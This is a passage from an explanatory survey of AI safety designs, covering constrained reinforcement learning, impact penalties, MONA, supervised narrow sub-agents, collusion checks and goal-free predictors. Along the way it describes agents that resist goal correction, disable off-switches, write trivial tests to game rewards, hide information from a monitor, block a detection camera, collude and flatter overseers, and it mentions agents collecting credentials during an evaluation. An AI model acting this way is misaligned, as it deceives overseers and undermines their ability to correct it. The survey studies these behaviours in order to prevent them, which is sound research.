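Lagrange multipliers kept the agents close to the limit but greatly reduced their reward. With TRPO, the limited agent earned about 30% as much reward as the unlimited one. The figure was about 45% in the environments with fewer hazards and 14% in those with more. CPO earned much more reward, but mostly by breaking the limit.

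These figures probably overstate how much reward the limits themselves take away. Agents without limits learned to walk with Doggo, but the agents with Lagrange multipliers earned almost no reward with it, so some of the lost reward came from a failure to learn. Ray and colleagues also tuned the methods by hand and warn that better settings may exist. The last column matters for any agent that learns in the real world, because standard methods of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. An agent may therefore break a limit many times before it learns to stay within it.

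Wagner and colleagues argue that using a budget of 25, a common choice in later work, confuses the problem with a setting of the algorithm, since no number of catastrophes is acceptable. They also explain why CPO earns little reward when the budget is zero. For example, a robot may be able to earn reward in a kitchen if it keeps away from the stove, but the quickest way to cut its cost is to enter the kitchen less often. CPO therefore pushes it out of the kitchen before it has learned to behave safely there. Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest available cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward.

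They prove that an idealised version approaches zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost, provided the problem has finitely many states and actions. The practical version approximates this one and has weaker guarantees. They report high safety and strong performance on Safety Gymnasium, an extended version of Safety Gym, but they assume that all training takes place where accidents do no harm.

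*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a harder set of tests built from the video game Doom. The agent sees only a first-person picture and has to judge distances and predict movement. In one task it collects weapons, and heavier ones earn more, but above a certain load it incurs a cost and slows down. The highest difficulty has worthless decoys, as well as acid pits that the agent may be too heavily loaded to jump over. The agent can always avoid the costs, yet the six methods that Tomilin and colleagues tried had clear shortcomings in balancing the task against the limit. The older tests are still in use, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) includes results on three tasks from Safety Gym.

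### Who names the costs

All these tests supply the cost function, but in real work the designer has to write it. Critics of constraints say that a designer who can't write down a complete reward may be no better at writing down a complete list of harms.

Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent costs by example, just as they teach it rewards. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good argument for familiar harms, and it explains why factories already have such rules. It doesn't apply to harms that nobody has thought of, such as Legionella in a system whose designers know only about energy.

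Designers might add the missing limits later. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) expects the first version of an agent's goals and constraints to contain loopholes, and gives people an input terminal for correcting them. But the agent may achieve its current goals better by preventing the correction. In Holtman's simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns twice as much for petrol cars as for electric ones, until people decide to penalise petrol cars. An ordinary agent gives up a tenth of its car production to fund lobbying that delays the change.

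Holtman stops the simulated agent from lobbying by adding a term to its reward that makes up for whatever it expects to lose from the change. He chose this over a penalty for lobbying because, he argues, an agent with enough to gain will look for loopholes in the penalty. People still have to find a loophole before they can close it, and Holtman warns that they may not always survive finding it.

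### Impact penalties

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, more than the task needs. With such a penalty, designers would not have to list every harm. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner developed with colleagues and describes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

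If designers give a factory robot the wrong goal and it goes to the wrong place, they can correct it. But if it breaks expensive machinery on the way, correcting the robot won't undo the damage. Broken machinery gets in the way of nearly every goal that involves the factory, including the one the robot should have had. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written that goal down.

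For an action a in situation s, the agent's score is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (w/n) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

R is the ordinary task reward, and there are n auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and w is the weight of the penalty. The agent is penalised for actions that would change how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, but it never pursues them.

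Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a crate in the way. It can push the crate into a corner, where the crate will get stuck, and earn a reward of 1, or it can walk round the crate and earn 0.95 because the trip takes longer. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action. There are three auxiliary goals.

| Attainable score on auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push the crate | Walk round |
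|---|---|---|---|
| Crate by the door | 0.80 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Crate by the window | 0.60 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Robot by the window | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

With w = 0.5, pushing the crate scores 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 and walking round scores about 0.94, so the robot walks round. It does this without being told that crates in corners are bad. With w = 0.1, pushing scores 0.953 and walking round scores 0.948, so the robot pushes the crate. The choice changes at a weight of about 0.11.

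The formula also penalises increases in ability. Turner gives the example of an agent that disables its off-switch and so becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. If only losses of ability counted, the formula would not penalise disabling the switch. Penalising gains as well gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone and, more generally, not to gather power that the task doesn't require.

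### Compared with what?

The penalty depends on a baseline, the state of affairs against which the agent measures change. Turner compared several baselines in small grid worlds.

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline also penalises changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In one test, an agent with this baseline stopped a pallet that was on its way to a worker, because the delivery would have changed the room.

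A designer could instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted, but this creates a different problem. Turner put a vase on a conveyor belt that would carry it to destruction and rewarded the agent for rescuing it. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back so that it broke, because a surviving vase counted as a change.

At each step, AUP's standard baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from that point on. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes a safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. But comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, and one auxiliary goal earns 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately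 appears to change very little. With Turner's discount for future rewards, the penalty is 1 when it should be about 250.

An agent can correct this by using a model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing for several steps. With a perfect model, AUP passed all five of Turner's tests. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test.

### SafeLife

These grid worlds had only dozens of possible states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provides a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Its reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, but the testers record how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

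Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used AUP here with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how to raise that number, then trained on the real task with the penalty. The comparison below is with PPO without a penalty.

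| Task | Reward relative to PPO | Side effects relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless goal helped. Turner suspects that destroying a pattern reduces the agent's ability to pursue most goals, so measuring its ability to pursue almost any one of them will reveal the damage. He also thinks the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards. If so, those rewards don't show that an agent can be cautious without performing worse.

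Agents trained with a simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells. But they earned less reward there, and when cells appeared at random they usually earned none. AUP's success also varied with the levels. In a separate set of trials on the easiest task, AUP with the same settings earned 98% of PPO's reward but still caused just over half as many side effects. These are promising results for 2020, though only changes to green cells counted as side effects in this game.

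### The weight, and tasks that need a large change

The designer still has to choose the weight w, and Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties applies here too, since nobody knows beforehand which weight gives the right amount of caution. In SafeLife, Turner gradually raised w to 0.1 during training. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more careful, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving. He suggests starting with a high weight and reducing it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible, but the weight at which an agent becomes useful may already be too low to be safe.

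Tasks whose purpose is a large change are harder to handle with a penalty. Suppose an agent has to build a flood barrier for a city. The barrier itself changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals by 40 units, and building it carelessly adds another 2. The agent will build the barrier only if the penalty for 40 units is smaller than the reward. The penalty for the extra 2 units is then less than 5% of the reward, so the agent will be careless whenever that saves more than 5% of the reward. The designer could exempt the barrier from the penalty, but would then have to specify which effects count as part of the barrier, which is much of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid.

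An impact penalty might also miss Legionella. AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, and the agent can turn the hot-water tank back up at any time. The illness is not reversible, but it would add to the penalty only if an auxiliary goal depended on people's health and the agent could predict the effect weeks ahead. The penalty can therefore cover harms the designer didn't foresee, but only if the agent can detect them.

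### Short planning horizons

Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan. Many of the most worrying forms of reward hacking take several steps, including an early step whose only use is to make a later reward easier to get. An agent with no incentive to set up later rewards would have no reason to learn such strategies.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it expects to earn afterwards:

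r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …],

where γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an approval score:

r(s_i, a_i) + A(s_i, a_i).

An overseer, usually a person or a model acting for one, sets A by judging how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task, without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only one step at a time and only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. The overseer gives this approval during training, so nobody has to approve every step once the agent is in use.

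Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests, although both models had the same feedback at each step.

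In the second setting, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures as a cause for concern. The monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the agent scored about as well as possible without that information.

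The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught the agent to conceal what it was doing. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it.

The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but an agent could score with both boxes by first using one to block the camera. An agent with a horizon of one step and accurate approval scored once, as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors they could find a horizon at which it did the task without cheating.

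### What approval requires

The overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating. In the programming task, nobody told the agent that its tests were too simple. But the approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with each loan summary, the agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and the cheating returned. More expert overseers can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so give the summary a high approval score.

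MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. On the list of energy plans, turning down the hot-water tank is one step, and an overseer who knew nothing about Legionella would approve it as an easy saving. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but they don't know how small the steps would have to be for agents much more capable than people. The agent could still learn to mislead the overseer about the current step, and it might plan ahead for reasons unrelated to this part of its training.

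MONA's drawback is that the agent misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA to allow better performance than imitating people, since it is easier to recognise a good step than to think of one. Their experiments provide little evidence of how much performance MONA would lose in ordinary work, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and most of the reward MONA lost in them was reward the agent should not have received.

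In January 2025 they advised against using MONA for current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still detect and correct most cheating. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents began collecting credentials during a security evaluation.

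## The view that a supervisor should direct narrow sub-agents

The limits described so far apply to a single agent that does the whole job, but a designer can also divide the work among sub-agents. The agent that cut the energy bill was dangerous because it both chose the plan and controlled the hot water. A designer could have one sub-agent propose savings, another look for dangers to health, and a third change the settings only after someone approves. No single component could then both choose a harmful plan and carry it out. The supervisor that coordinates the sub-agents may be software, a person or both.

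Large organisations already work this way. The employee who chooses a supplier usually can't approve the payment as well, and this prevents a lot of fraud without anyone having to prove that either employee is honest.

Supporters also expect this approach to reduce usefulness less than other limits do. A quantilizer limits how hard it optimises on every choice, and an agent with an impact penalty avoids large changes even when the task requires them. A narrow sub-agent can optimise its piece of the task as hard as it can, because the piece's small size is supposed to keep it safe.

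### Comprehensive AI Services

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest version of this view, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Most AI at the time did a particular job, such as translating text or recognising speech, and he argues that far more capable AI could take the same form. He objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one mind with one goal.

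Shah's summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as any AI that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service takes in a text, returns another text and stops. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology might improve its translations, but would not give it any other task. So a service can have a narrow task and broad knowledge of the world.

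Developing AI systems is also work that people do, and Drexler expects AI to take it over piece by piece. Some services would interpret what a customer wants and ask about anything unclear. Others would design a system, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. When someone needs a service that does not exist, the development services can train a new one or combine several existing ones. The collection can therefore come to do almost anything, although each service does one job. AI could also improve very quickly without any system having to rewrite itself, because better services would help to build better ones.

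Keeping development separate from use helps with safety because testers can examine the version that people will use. A finished translation service, for example, doesn't need the machinery that built it, and it stays the same until the next upgrade.

CAIS also addresses MIRI's example of an agent that has to cure cancer. A quantilizer is unlikely to find a cure because cures are so rare. Drexler discusses a similar example, in which an agent with this goal steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. He replies that nobody would sensibly treat cancer research as one task. Even a single diagnostic test draws on several kinds of expertise. Other people or systems decide which projects to fund, and the law already requires human oversight of clinical trials. Kidnapping patients would not help a service predict how a molecule binds to a protein, and unlike a quantilizer, the service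 is not biased against finding an extremely rare molecule that works.

### Bounded tasks and instrumental goals

People usually treat Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with any goal as a warning about powerful agents with bad goals. Drexler points out that the claim also allows a very intelligent system to have a very small goal, such as translating one sentence. Computing power and self-preservation are useful to an agent only if its goal extends far enough into the future for their benefits to outweigh the effort of securing them. Acquiring more computers, for example, would delay a system that only had to translate one sentence.

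If developers train services to be both good and efficient, training should remove such diversions. Drexler therefore expects strong optimisation to make a service more focused, while most writers on the subject expect it to make an agent more dangerous. Shah compares this to optimising a vehicle for speed, which produces a racing car, or for passengers, which produces a bus. Neither vehicle is good at everything.

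However, a narrow subject does not by itself make an agent safe. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an agent trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The limits on time and resources have to prevent this.

How tight a time limit has to be depends on the agent. Suppose a service has T minutes for a task and could spend a minutes gaining access to other computers, which would make it k times as fast. It would then get through k(T − a) minutes' worth of work instead of T, so the diversion is worthwhile if

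k(T − a) > T, or T > ak/(k − 1).

If access takes 50 minutes and makes the service ten times as fast, the diversion is worthwhile only when the service has more than about 56 minutes. A half-hour limit removes the incentive. But a more capable service might gain access in five minutes, which would make half an hour far too long. A time limit alone gets weaker as agents improve, so something outside the service must also enforce the limit on resources.

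Drexler accepts that the usual instrumental goals would still appear in the system as a whole. Useful services would stay in operation, and their owners would buy more computers for them. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. He thinks seeing a single will behind them would be as misleading as seeing one behind a national economy.

Shah has a reservation about services that keep learning or planning while in use. A service that can write notes to itself may be able to plan in ways that its training never tested. This concern is more serious now than in 2019 because many current agents work on long tasks and keep notes as they go.

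### Preventing collusion

Checks are useless if the sub-agents doing the checking collude with those they check. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Ask several systems for proposals |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails if anyone refuses | Let any critic expose a bad plan |
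| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Train critics separately and reward them for finding faults |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions that are mostly hidden | Start a fresh copy, with no memory, for each problem |
| Everyone understands the whole arrangement | Each participant knows little about the rest | Provide only the information a task needs |

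Most of these measures are good engineering anyway. Companies already ask for competing proposals and pay outsiders to look for weaknesses.

The benefit of using several critics depends on how different they are. If three critics each miss a harmful plan 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they always miss the same plans, the figure stays at 20%, and the second and third critics add nothing.

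Drexler also considers a worst case in which extremely intelligent systems infer that others like themselves must exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also infer that some of the others were unlike them, including judges with opposite goals, and would conclude that deception was too risky. This reply is weaker if the judges are not really different, for example because all the sub-agents share one foundation model. The incident with OpenAI's agents in July 2026 also showed that unplanned cooperation can happen, though that evaluation did not test Drexler's conditions.

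### Designing and ordering a part

Suppose a hospital engineer needs a steel bracket that can hold a 40-kilogram pump, costs no more than £200 and arrives within two weeks. Drexler describes how a group of services could design such a part, and the same principles can apply to buying it.

The system first divides the job among services. One asks the engineer for any missing details, such as how much the pump vibrates. Another turns the answers into a technical specification with dimensions, loads and a price limit. The division is meant to ensure that no sub-agent has the whole job, from the request to a working pump, as its goal. It also lets the engineer correct any misunderstanding in the written specification before design begins.

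The supervisor then assigns the pieces. It sends the specification to several design services and will later send the chosen drawing to a purchasing service. Each service is a fixed version that its developers have already tested on this kind of work, which should make its behaviour predictable.

Every sub-agent gets only the tools and information it needs. A design service can simulate stress in the metal, but it has no internet access and no money. A purchasing service can ask approved suppliers for quotes, but it can't alter the drawing. These restrictions limit the damage from a mistake or a bad motive. Each service also starts each job with no memory of earlier ones, so it can't carry out a plan that spans several jobs.

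Independent critics then check the design. One tests whether the bracket is strong enough, and another looks for ways it could injure the person installing it. Drexler also suggests a critic that predicts what people would disapprove of, which developers could train on news, law, fiction and other records of how people react to events. Such a critic might help catch harms the designer has never thought of. For example, many people have written about Legionella, so a critic trained on their writing could flag a plan for a cooler hot-water tank even if nobody on the project knew the risk.

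The engineer then chooses from a short list of designs, with the costs and risks of each. This keeps the decision with a person, but a service that earns its reward when the finished bracket works well has a reason to talk the engineer into accepting its design. Suppose design A is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while design B is worth 7 and has a 90% chance because its description is flattering. A service that maximises

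P(accepted) × E[value | accepted]

will recommend B, which scores 6.3 against 5 for A. Drexler would have it maximise only E[value | accepted], the expected value if the engineer accepts. The service then recommends A and gains nothing from flattery. He warns that competition between developers may still favour advice that people like over advice that is good for them.

After approval, a payment service places the order with a card that works once, for one supplier and for no more than £200. The bank enforces these limits. A faulty service could still buy the wrong bracket, but it couldn't buy a thousand of them.

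The task ends when the bracket arrives or the two weeks run out. The system then cancels all remaining permissions and shuts down the copies of the services that worked on the job. No sub-agent gains anything by staying on, because none has work left. A separate development process can use records of how the bracket performs to improve the next version of the design service.

### Open agency

Drexler returned to the idea in February 2023, when a single large language model could already do many of the jobs he had assigned to separate services. His "open agency" model therefore focuses on roles. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between them, and further models carry out the chosen plan in stages while others monitor the results. People can inspect the proposals and criticisms that pass between the models, so nobody has to understand how each model works inside.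 The focus on roles makes the design easier to build with current models, but it also makes the critics more alike.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as "davidad", proposed an "open agency architecture" in December 2022 that relies less on the judgement of critics. People and AI systems would build an explicit mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. The system would then use a policy only if it came with a proof that the risk of those outcomes was low enough according to the model.

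For the bracket, the proof might show that the steel can carry the pump under every load in the model. A proof is much stronger evidence than the opinion of three critics, and the system that wrote it doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a simple program can check the proof. But if the model leaves out corrosion from hot water, the bracket can still break even if the proof is correct.

### Mozi

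Many teams now build systems with a supervisor and workers. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for drug discovery, where an early mistake, such as starting with the wrong protein, can waste hours of later simulation.

Mozi's supervisor decides whether a request is direct, simple or complex. It answers a direct request immediately and gives a simple one to a single worker. For a complex request, it writes a plan with as few steps as possible, up to a set limit, and assigns each step to a worker. After each result, it can continue, change the remaining steps, or stop if it has enough information. It then combines the results into an answer.

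Each worker has its own instructions and working memory. A research worker searches the scientific literature, and a computation worker runs jobs such as docking, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. Mozi's code removes tools from each worker's list according to its role, rather than relying on instructions, which language models sometimes fail to follow. In "strict" mode, which is for real use, the research worker has no docking tool, so it can't start docking jobs. A "permissive" mode for debugging gives the workers the full set of tools.

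The filter is better than an instruction because it works however the research worker behaves. But it controls only which tools a worker can call directly. The supervisor passes earlier results to later workers, so a false statement from the research worker could still lead the computation worker to run the wrong simulation. The filter also can't stop a worker from misusing a tool it is allowed to use.

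Mozi stops at certain points so that a person can approve the work, correct a setting or return to an earlier stage. In a trial run on Parkinson's disease, an expert overrode the software's prediction of where a drug should bind to the protein. Mozi then screened 377,760 compounds, and the whole run took about 35 minutes.

Unlike the system in the bracket example, Mozi has no separate critic to review the supervisor's work. The supervisor reviews its own progress when prompted, so the same component makes the plan and decides whether it is working. Cao and colleagues mention another drug-discovery system, PharmaSwarm, in which a central model criticises the sub-agents' proposals. Mozi's stopping rule may also be weaker than it looks, because the published outline of the supervisor's procedure applies the step budget to the first plan but shows no limit on the steps the supervisor can add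 later.

The tests measured accuracy. On 54 classification tasks, Mozi got 33 right and Biomni, an earlier biomedical agent, got 20 when both used the same large model. With a smaller model, the scores were 25 and 23. On 28 very difficult questions about drug discovery, Mozi's best version got only six right. Cao and colleagues note that such scores combine the effects of the underlying model's knowledge, the quality of the tools and the supervisor's skill. The scores also can't show whether the filter would stop a worker that was trying to get around it.

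The computation worker had trouble choosing from a very large set of tools and sometimes repeated a failed call or invented settings that didn't exist. Short lists of tools may therefore make workers more accurate as well as safer. The harms that Cao and colleagues discuss are mostly wasted computing time, overwritten data and results that nobody can check. These are much milder than the disasters that concern Drexler.

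### Dividing for safety and dividing for performance

Some reasons for having a supervisor direct narrow workers have little to do with safety. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single universal model with many small ones, each an expert in one field. A supervisor, called an orchestrator, would divide questions among them. For a shipment delayed by a storm, one model might forecast the weather, another find the affected goods and a third work out who is legally responsible. Developers could add or replace an expert without retraining the others.

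Their main reasons are energy use, cost and depth of reasoning. They propose choosing the model M that maximises

P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M)),

where P is its performance in its field, E is the energy it uses over its lifetime, C is its cost and λ depends on the conditions of use. The formula has no term for harm. Belova and colleagues do argue that separate experts are easier to inspect and align, and they want a person to confirm irreversible actions. But a developer who followed the formula alone would return to a single universal model as soon as it became cheap and efficient enough. A developer who had divided the system for safety would have a reason not to.

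The two purposes also lead to different designs.

| Design choice | Divided for performance | Divided for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between sub-agents | They consult each other freely | Each sees only what it needs |
| Memory | They pool their experience | A fresh copy starts each task |
| Tools | Any that improve the result | Only those the task requires |
| Disagreement | They debate until they agree | One critic can stop a plan |

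Each of these safety choices can make the system less useful. Belova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a shared memory improved agents' results on complex tasks by about 21%, and Drexler's memory-free services would not get that gain.

Sometimes one choice serves both purposes. Mozi gives each worker a separate memory to reduce how much text the models have to process, and this also limits the information each worker has. A later version might merge the memories to improve performance without anyone realising that this removed a safeguard.

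### Does the supervisor have to be general?

A serious objection is that the supervisor may need the general intelligence that the design was supposed to avoid. To divide an unfamiliar task, it has to know which expertise is relevant, and to combine the results, it has to notice when they don't fit together. A supervisor that knows nothing about Legionella may never ask a health expert to look at the hot-water tank. Belova and colleagues, who favour this kind of system, describe the supervisor's work as dynamic planning, in which it decides which experts to use, in what order and with what information. If developers train a supervisor to get good results on any task, however long, the result may be a general-purpose agent that uses the other agents as tools.

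Drexler's main reply is that broad understanding doesn't require a broad goal, as translation shows. He also argues that coordination consists of bounded tasks, such as consulting users, choosing services, supplying resources and monitoring quality. In the bracket example, one service could propose how to divide the work and another could look for missing expertise, without either needing the goal of getting the pump running.

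This reply works only if difficult tasks can be divided in this way. Shah compares CAIS to iterated amplification, a proposal for repeatedly breaking a hard question into easier ones until a simple system can answer each. Designing a bracket is easy to divide into smaller tasks, but running a company for ten years might not be, because decisions about staff, products and money affect one another, and someone has to notice when the whole plan no longer makes sense.

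Drexler would leave such strategic decisions to people. He accepts that software will take over decisions that require great speed, such as guiding a missile, but strategy usually leaves time to think. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options to a person. A critic could reply that the person would then be like a company's board, which can dismiss the chief executive but rarely knows enough to overrule one. But boards still have real power, and a system that can only suggest options has to wait for a person to choose one.

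Shah doubted that the division would last. In computer vision and language processing, developers have often got better results by training one system on a whole task than by connecting separate parts. He therefore expected that a single general agent, once someone could build it, would outperform a collection of services at most tasks, which would give developers a reason to abandon the safer design.

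### Which services come first

Even if every service stays narrow, the dangerous ones may arrive before the ones that protect people from them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI safety, raises this problem in the comments under Shah's summary. A service that finds weaknesses in software needs technical skill in one field, while one that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society has to understand politics, economics and psychology together, with few past cases to learn from. Dai worries that some crucial safety services will depend on many simpler services and appear only after access to those has become hard to restrict.

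Shah was more hopeful. He suggested services that would look for disruptive effects, irreversible choices and people's blind spots. When Dai asked how anyone would build them, Shah said he had no detailed account and was relying on the general trend of AI managing more complex tasks over time. He agreed with Dai's point about the order.

Drexler answers that people could use very capable services to prepare strong defences before anyone builds a dangerous general agent. Dai doubts that there would be time for this, because someone could combine the services into such an agent as soon as the services existed. Drexler concedes that CAIS would make general agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build one unless others actively prevent it.

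This is a strong objection to relying on services to protect a whole society, but a much weaker one to a hospital using them to buy brackets safely, because the hospital's system can be safer than a single agent regardless of what other people build.

### Trust in the top layer

The safety of the whole system may also depend on the supervisor alone. Three independent critics might together miss only 0.8% of harmful plans, but if the supervisor fails to send them a plan 5% of the time, about 5.8% of harmful plans will get through. Adding more critics cannot reduce that figure below 5%.

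A supervisor with a harmful goal would be worse than a forgetful one, and limits on tools mainly protect against the sub-agents. For example, Mozi's filter prevents the research worker from starting a docking job, but the supervisor can give the job to the computation worker.

Designers can deal with part of this by taking powers away from the supervisor. In the bracket example, the bank enforces the spending limit. A fixed rule could also send every design to the same critics, who would report directly to the engineer. The supervisor then couldn't hide a bad design or pay for it without approval. This works well for routine jobs, but for an unfamiliar task someone still has to decide which critics are needed.

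The plan can also be dangerous. Dai imagines asking a bounded service for a plan to cure cancer. The service finishes and stops, but its plan might include deceiving anyone who could interfere. If someone in a hurry skipped human review and gave the plan straight to machines, the machines would carry out the deception even though the planning service had no long-term goal.

Shah replied that the harmful goals would at least be in the plan, where people and other services could find them. He also thought it should be possible to ask for a plan that interprets the request sensibly instead of literally. He expected such problems to be easier to fix than hidden goals inside an agent, though he said he couldn't really explain why. A written plan is easier to inspect than a neural network, but a plan for curing cancer might run to thousands of pages, and the reviewers would need AI systems to help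 them read it. Those systems would have to be trustworthy too, which is one reason some researchers want the supervising system to have no goals of its own.

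## The view that the supervising system should have no goals

An AI system that checks a very capable agent has to be very capable itself, and if it also has goals, someone has to check it too. Some researchers hope to avoid this regress by having the most capable component only predict and explain, while people or simpler software decide what to do with its answers.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an early version of this view in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which he thought had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than a person can but does not act to maximise any utility. A tool AI would likewise predict the results of each possible action, score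 them and display the best action instead of carrying it out.

The person reading the display can reject a plan, which is a real safeguard. But given the list of 1,000 energy plans, the tool would still rank the harmful one first, because it uses the same faulty score as a maximiser. Critics also expect that people will turn these tools into agents by connecting them to the world.

### Scientist AI

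Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a system that doesn't rank actions. LawZero, a nonprofit where he directs research, is developing the system under the name Scientist AI.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. A narrow agent has limited intelligence and few affordances. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its actions would be limited to giving probabilities.

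It has two components. The first, a world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. It gives each theory a weight proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory).

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight, so it has to fit the data much better to reach the same weight. The second component, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories according to their weights.

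Suppose an engineer asks how likely it is that lowering the temperature of a hot-water tank will make someone ill. One theory, with a weight of 0.9, gives a probability of 0.1%. Another, with a weight of 0.1, predicts that bacteria will multiply and gives 50%. The weighted average is about 5%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would answer 0.1%. Averaging therefore takes account of a danger that only the less likely theory predicts, provided that the world model has generated that theory.

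Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to learn to approximate that average. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct probabilities and so make it safer, whereas it tends to make agents more dangerous. More computing power would not make up for missing data.

In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing large model to generate explanations, then use that model as a guardrail. In the longer term, they want to train a new system from scratch, because existing models have learned to imitate people and seek their approval. Scientist AI could also help scientists choose experiments. If two theories fit the data equally well, the system would average over them without trying to find out which is right, but a person could ask it which experiment would distinguish them.

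### A guardrail decision

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes deploying a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to cause harm, and a simple rule then allows or blocks it.

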